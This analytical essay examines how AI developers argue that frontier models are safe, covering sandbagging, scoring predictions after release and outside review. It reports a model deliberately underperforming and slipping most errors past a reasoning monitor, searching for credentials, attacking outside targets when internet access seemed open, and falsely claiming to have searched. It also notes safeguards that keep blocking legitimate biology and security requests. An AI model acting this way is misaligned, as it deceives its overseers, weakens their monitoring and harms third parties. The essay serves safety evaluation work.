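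*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) describes the inability argument that a system isn't capable enough to cause serious harm even if it tries. The paper sketches a safety case based on this argument but doesn't claim that such a case would be sound, even for near-future systems.

The alternative is a control argument, in which the developer accepts that the system could cause serious harm and argues that restrictions prevent it. In an example from *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026), the developer also has to show that nobody will modify the system to remove the restrictions or steal its weights. An inability argument needs neither claim, so it is simpler to defend while it is true. The same guide groups inability with trained refusal, because both are limits inside the model. But a safety case should treat them separately, because a jailbreak can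 defeat a refusal but can't give a model knowledge it lacks.

Inability arguments get weaker as models improve. If a model fails at every step of an attack, even a crude test will show it. Once the model succeeds at some steps, the argument depends on the remaining steps being essential, on the tests measuring them properly, and on nobody getting more out of the model with better tools. The biology results that OpenAI published for GPT-6 Astra show an argument that has largely given way:

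| Test of laboratory skill | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as successes | Expert level used as the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 55.8% | 63.1% | 31% |
| Errors in published protocols | 41.4% | 45.4% | 54% |
| Unwritten practical knowledge | 63.3% | 90.0% | 80% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 48.4% | 63.5% | 36.4% |

OpenAI counts refusals as successes because a model that declines to answer may still know the answer. On the test of practical knowledge, this raises Astra's score from below the threshold to above it. With three of the four scores above threshold, OpenAI treats Astra as High in biology as a precaution, but says that studies of people working in real laboratories may change that conclusion. Two of the four tests may also have become too easy to be informative.

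For the more severe Critical level in biology, OpenAI still relies on the argument that Astra lacks the capability. Astra scored below the threshold on all four current tests, though it scored 0.53 against a threshold of 0.60 on the one that involved predicting how well altered virus shells would package. OpenAI describes such thresholds as preliminary.

A low test score is evidence that a model lacks a capability only if the model was trying to do well. OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate errors, compared with nearly all of them for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch such underperformance if Astra attempted it covertly. Because Astra was following instructions,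 these results are not evidence that it underperforms without being told to. Still, an argument that a model like this lacks a capability also needs evidence that the model did not deliberately underperform.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) gives reviewers a checklist of ways an inability argument for hacking can fail. The argument might be circular if someone designed the test assuming that AI lacks the ability being tested. Attackers might have undisclosed AI tools. The checklist also has developers consider at least one route of attack that the literature doesn't discuss, which is good practice but can't show how many others they have missed.

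### The parts of a useful statement

For other people to use a statement of limits, it should give the claim, the conditions tested, the conditions not tested, the degree of confidence and the evidence that would change the conclusion. The table applies this to a claim about alignment in the safety overview that OpenAI published with GPT-6 Astra, and to Anthropic's claim that Mythos 5.1 falls short of CB-2, its threshold for help with new kinds of weapon:

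| Part | OpenAI on Astra | Anthropic on Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | It is better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol | It can't replace the rare experts needed to develop a new chemical or biological weapon |
| Conditions tested | New alignment tests and over 54,000 simulated internal coding tasks | Attempts by experts and non-experts to plan attacks, a planning exercise and two automated biology tasks |
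| Conditions not tested | None given | Few given, though experts mostly used an earlier version |
| Confidence | None given | "Some uncertainty" |
| Evidence that would change it | None given | None given directly |

OpenAI's full system card fills some of these gaps. The simulation regenerated only the last turn of each recorded job, and another model generated many of the tools' responses. The monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of 54,218 tasks for Astra and 73 for Sol. But Astra's reasoning showed signs that it suspected it was being tested in 9.6% of the tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol, and Astra was flagged more often for searching for passwords and other credentials. OpenAI also warns that its staff's work differs from its customers' work.

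Astra never attacked the bait in OpenAI's test, but Britain's AI Security Institute tried a condition that OpenAI's own tests had not covered. It gave Astra simulated hacking problems in which internet access seemed to be on by accident. When the rules didn't mention the internet, Astra took malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs, for example by trying to slip harmful code into someone else's software project. OpenAI's result alone would probably not have led a reader to expect that many. When the rules more explicitly forbade internet access, the number fell to 2 of 500. The institute doesn't yet know to what extent Astra acted this way because it had guessed that the targets were simulated.

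Apollo Research had three days to test Astra and also saw little misbehaviour, but the possibility of a test came up in the model's reasoning in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how much reasoning it was allowed. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction. Reporting the rates along with the reason they are weak evidence is more useful to readers than reporting the rates alone.

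Anthropic gives fuller reasons for its claim about Mythos 5.1. Experts found that the model rarely had original ideas, judged strategy poorly and made mistakes that only a specialist would catch. They rated its help from 0 to 4, where 4 means insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert, and no expert has yet given any model a 4. To complete its statement, Anthropic could have said how many ratings of 4 would change its mind. Some evidence counted against the claim. In the planning exercise, five biologists worked with AI specialists on plans to protect a crop from an engineered disease, and graders couldn't reliably distinguish the general biologists' plans from the plant specialists'. Anthropic still applied its extra biology safeguards, so it did not rely entirely on its own judgement.

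OpenAI's claim that Astra "is better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol" could be made checkable. In this version the test results are real, while the forecast, the confidence and the response are invented:

> Our monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol on 54,218 recorded coding tasks from our staff. We regenerated one turn per task and simulated many of the tools. This test did not cover customers' work or whole jobs lasting several days. We are 90% confident that in Astra's first month of internal use, the same monitor will flag fewer than one task in 1,000. If it flags more, we will withdraw this claim and return Astra to restricted use.

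Anyone with the monitoring data could check this sentence after a month, whereas the original is hard to prove wrong. The new version would also give OpenAI's staff a reason to look at the data. OpenAI's promise about monitoring also needs to be easier to check. The company writes that it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit", unless it has new ways to demonstrate alignment, but it doesn't say what the limit is.

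### Scoring predictions after release

OpenAI researchers have tried something close to this. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model and replaced its last answer in each with one from a newer model. They used automated graders to count each kind of misbehaviour in the new answers, and from those counts predicted how often each kind would occur once people were using the new model. After its release, they measured the actual rates with the same graders.

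For GPT-5.4, they recorded three hypotheses in advance, covering 20 kinds of misbehaviour. They expected the simulation to predict rates better than a set of deliberately difficult prompts did, and it did, though the result was only just statistically significant (p = 0.047). They expected it to beat the assumption that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model, but overall it did not. They also expected no new kind of misbehaviour to appear at a rate above about 3 in 100,000, and found none. A company that chose its hypotheses afterwards could easily have left out the one that failed.

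That failure is partly due to most rates barely changing between the two models, which makes a forecast of no change hard to beat. The simulation did better on larger changes, where a warning matters more. Among comparable kinds of misbehaviour whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 using the difficult prompts.

Its worst forecast concerned a habit of using the web browser as a calculator while pretending to have searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute the error mainly to differences between the simulation and the live software, which they have since tried to fix. Nobody would have known the size of the error if they had not recorded a numerical forecast.

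The researchers fixed their predictions before looking at the outcomes, but they used a method they had updated after GPT-5.4 was public, so the predictions were not strictly made before release. An outsider would have more reason to trust a forecast that the company had given to an auditor before launch.

Predictions about the worst dangers are hard to score, because these dangers are usually too rare to appear in a simulation, and waiting for a real attack, such as a biological one, is unacceptable. A company can instead predict something it will learn sooner, such as how experts will rate the next model or how much its score will rise with ten times as much computing power.

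### Outside review and corrections

*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* examines Anthropic's claim about new weapons from the published evidence alone. The reviewers agree that the model probably doesn't cross the threshold, but think the conclusion relies too heavily on a few people's opinions. Only three experts rated the model's help with chemical weapons, and one of them gave it a score of 0. The reviewers also estimate that the human participants in one automated biology task had two to ten times the model's resources, so the model's score may be too low. They would like Anthropic to show how the score changes with more computing power.

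The reviewers object most strongly that no outsiders assessed chemical and biological risks before release, although Anthropic had given outsiders access for other risks, such as those from autonomous AI. Their own review can't replace such an assessment, because they saw none of the private data. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compares how open and verifiable the cards of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are, without assessing the models themselves. It can therefore reveal a missing condition but not a wrong result.

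Companies also correct their own cards. On 9 September, six days after Astra's release, OpenAI added a warning that a lack of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings. Later that month it corrected Astra's scores on a health test that it had set up wrongly. These changes are to its credit, and a dated list of them lets readers see what the card said on launch day. But some customers were already using Astra when the warning appeared, so it came too late to inform their decision to start.

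In June, Anthropic (2026) corrected the description of alignment risk in the summary of its Mythos 5 card from "low" to "very low", to match the body of the card. In September it raised its assessment for Mythos 5.1 to "low", citing uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests. Readers could interpret the difference between "low" and "very low" more easily if Anthropic attached a range of probabilities to each term.

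### Objections to "cannot rule out"

A statement that a danger remains possible is about whether the evidence meets a standard. If the standard is clear, people can settle that in either direction, even though no finite set of tests proves that a model could never do something. This answers the objection that nobody can refute such a statement. Anthropic found Claude 3.7 Sonnet far enough below its threshold. OpenAI said on 7 August that it could not rule out Critical ability in cybersecurity for Astra, and 25 days later it concluded that the model had that ability.

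A danger is usually easier to confirm than to exclude, because one success shows that a model can do something. In OpenAI's tests, Astra broke into a browser after 29 hours, but the experts then found that this copy lacked some of the normal protections. They asked it to try the official version, and it succeeded after another 12 hours. If they had stopped after the first day, they would have had another inconclusive result. It is harder to test whether a model can help people make weapons, since the most direct experiment would be to let novices try. This may be why the question about CB-1 has stayed open for so long.

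People can also use the phrase to excuse an endless hold. If the shop requires that the agent never make an error, no number of clean cases will be enough, and a manager who dislikes the agent can keep it waiting indefinitely. The shop can prevent this by setting a standard the agent could meet and a date by which someone must collect the missing evidence or explain why they haven't. At AI companies, the phrase has so far led to extra safeguards more than to long holds. Anthropic launched Opus 4 with its precautions already in place, and OpenAI released Astra less than four weeks after its first warning. The greater danger at these companies may be that nobody ever reviews the safeguards, which then keep blocking legitimate requests from biologists and security researchers.

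A warning that a product may be dangerously capable is also good publicity for it. OpenAI gave the news about Astra to a reporter first, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*. But the company also paused some of its work on the model, and a White House official told Axios that OpenAI had informed the administration of a plan to delay the release. Later tests supported the warning. Because a statement can be both true and good for business, readers can judge it by what the company gives up in making it, and by whether the company is equally open about uncertainties that make its product look worse. OpenAI showed that openness when it admitted that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, since few customers would buy a model for that reason.
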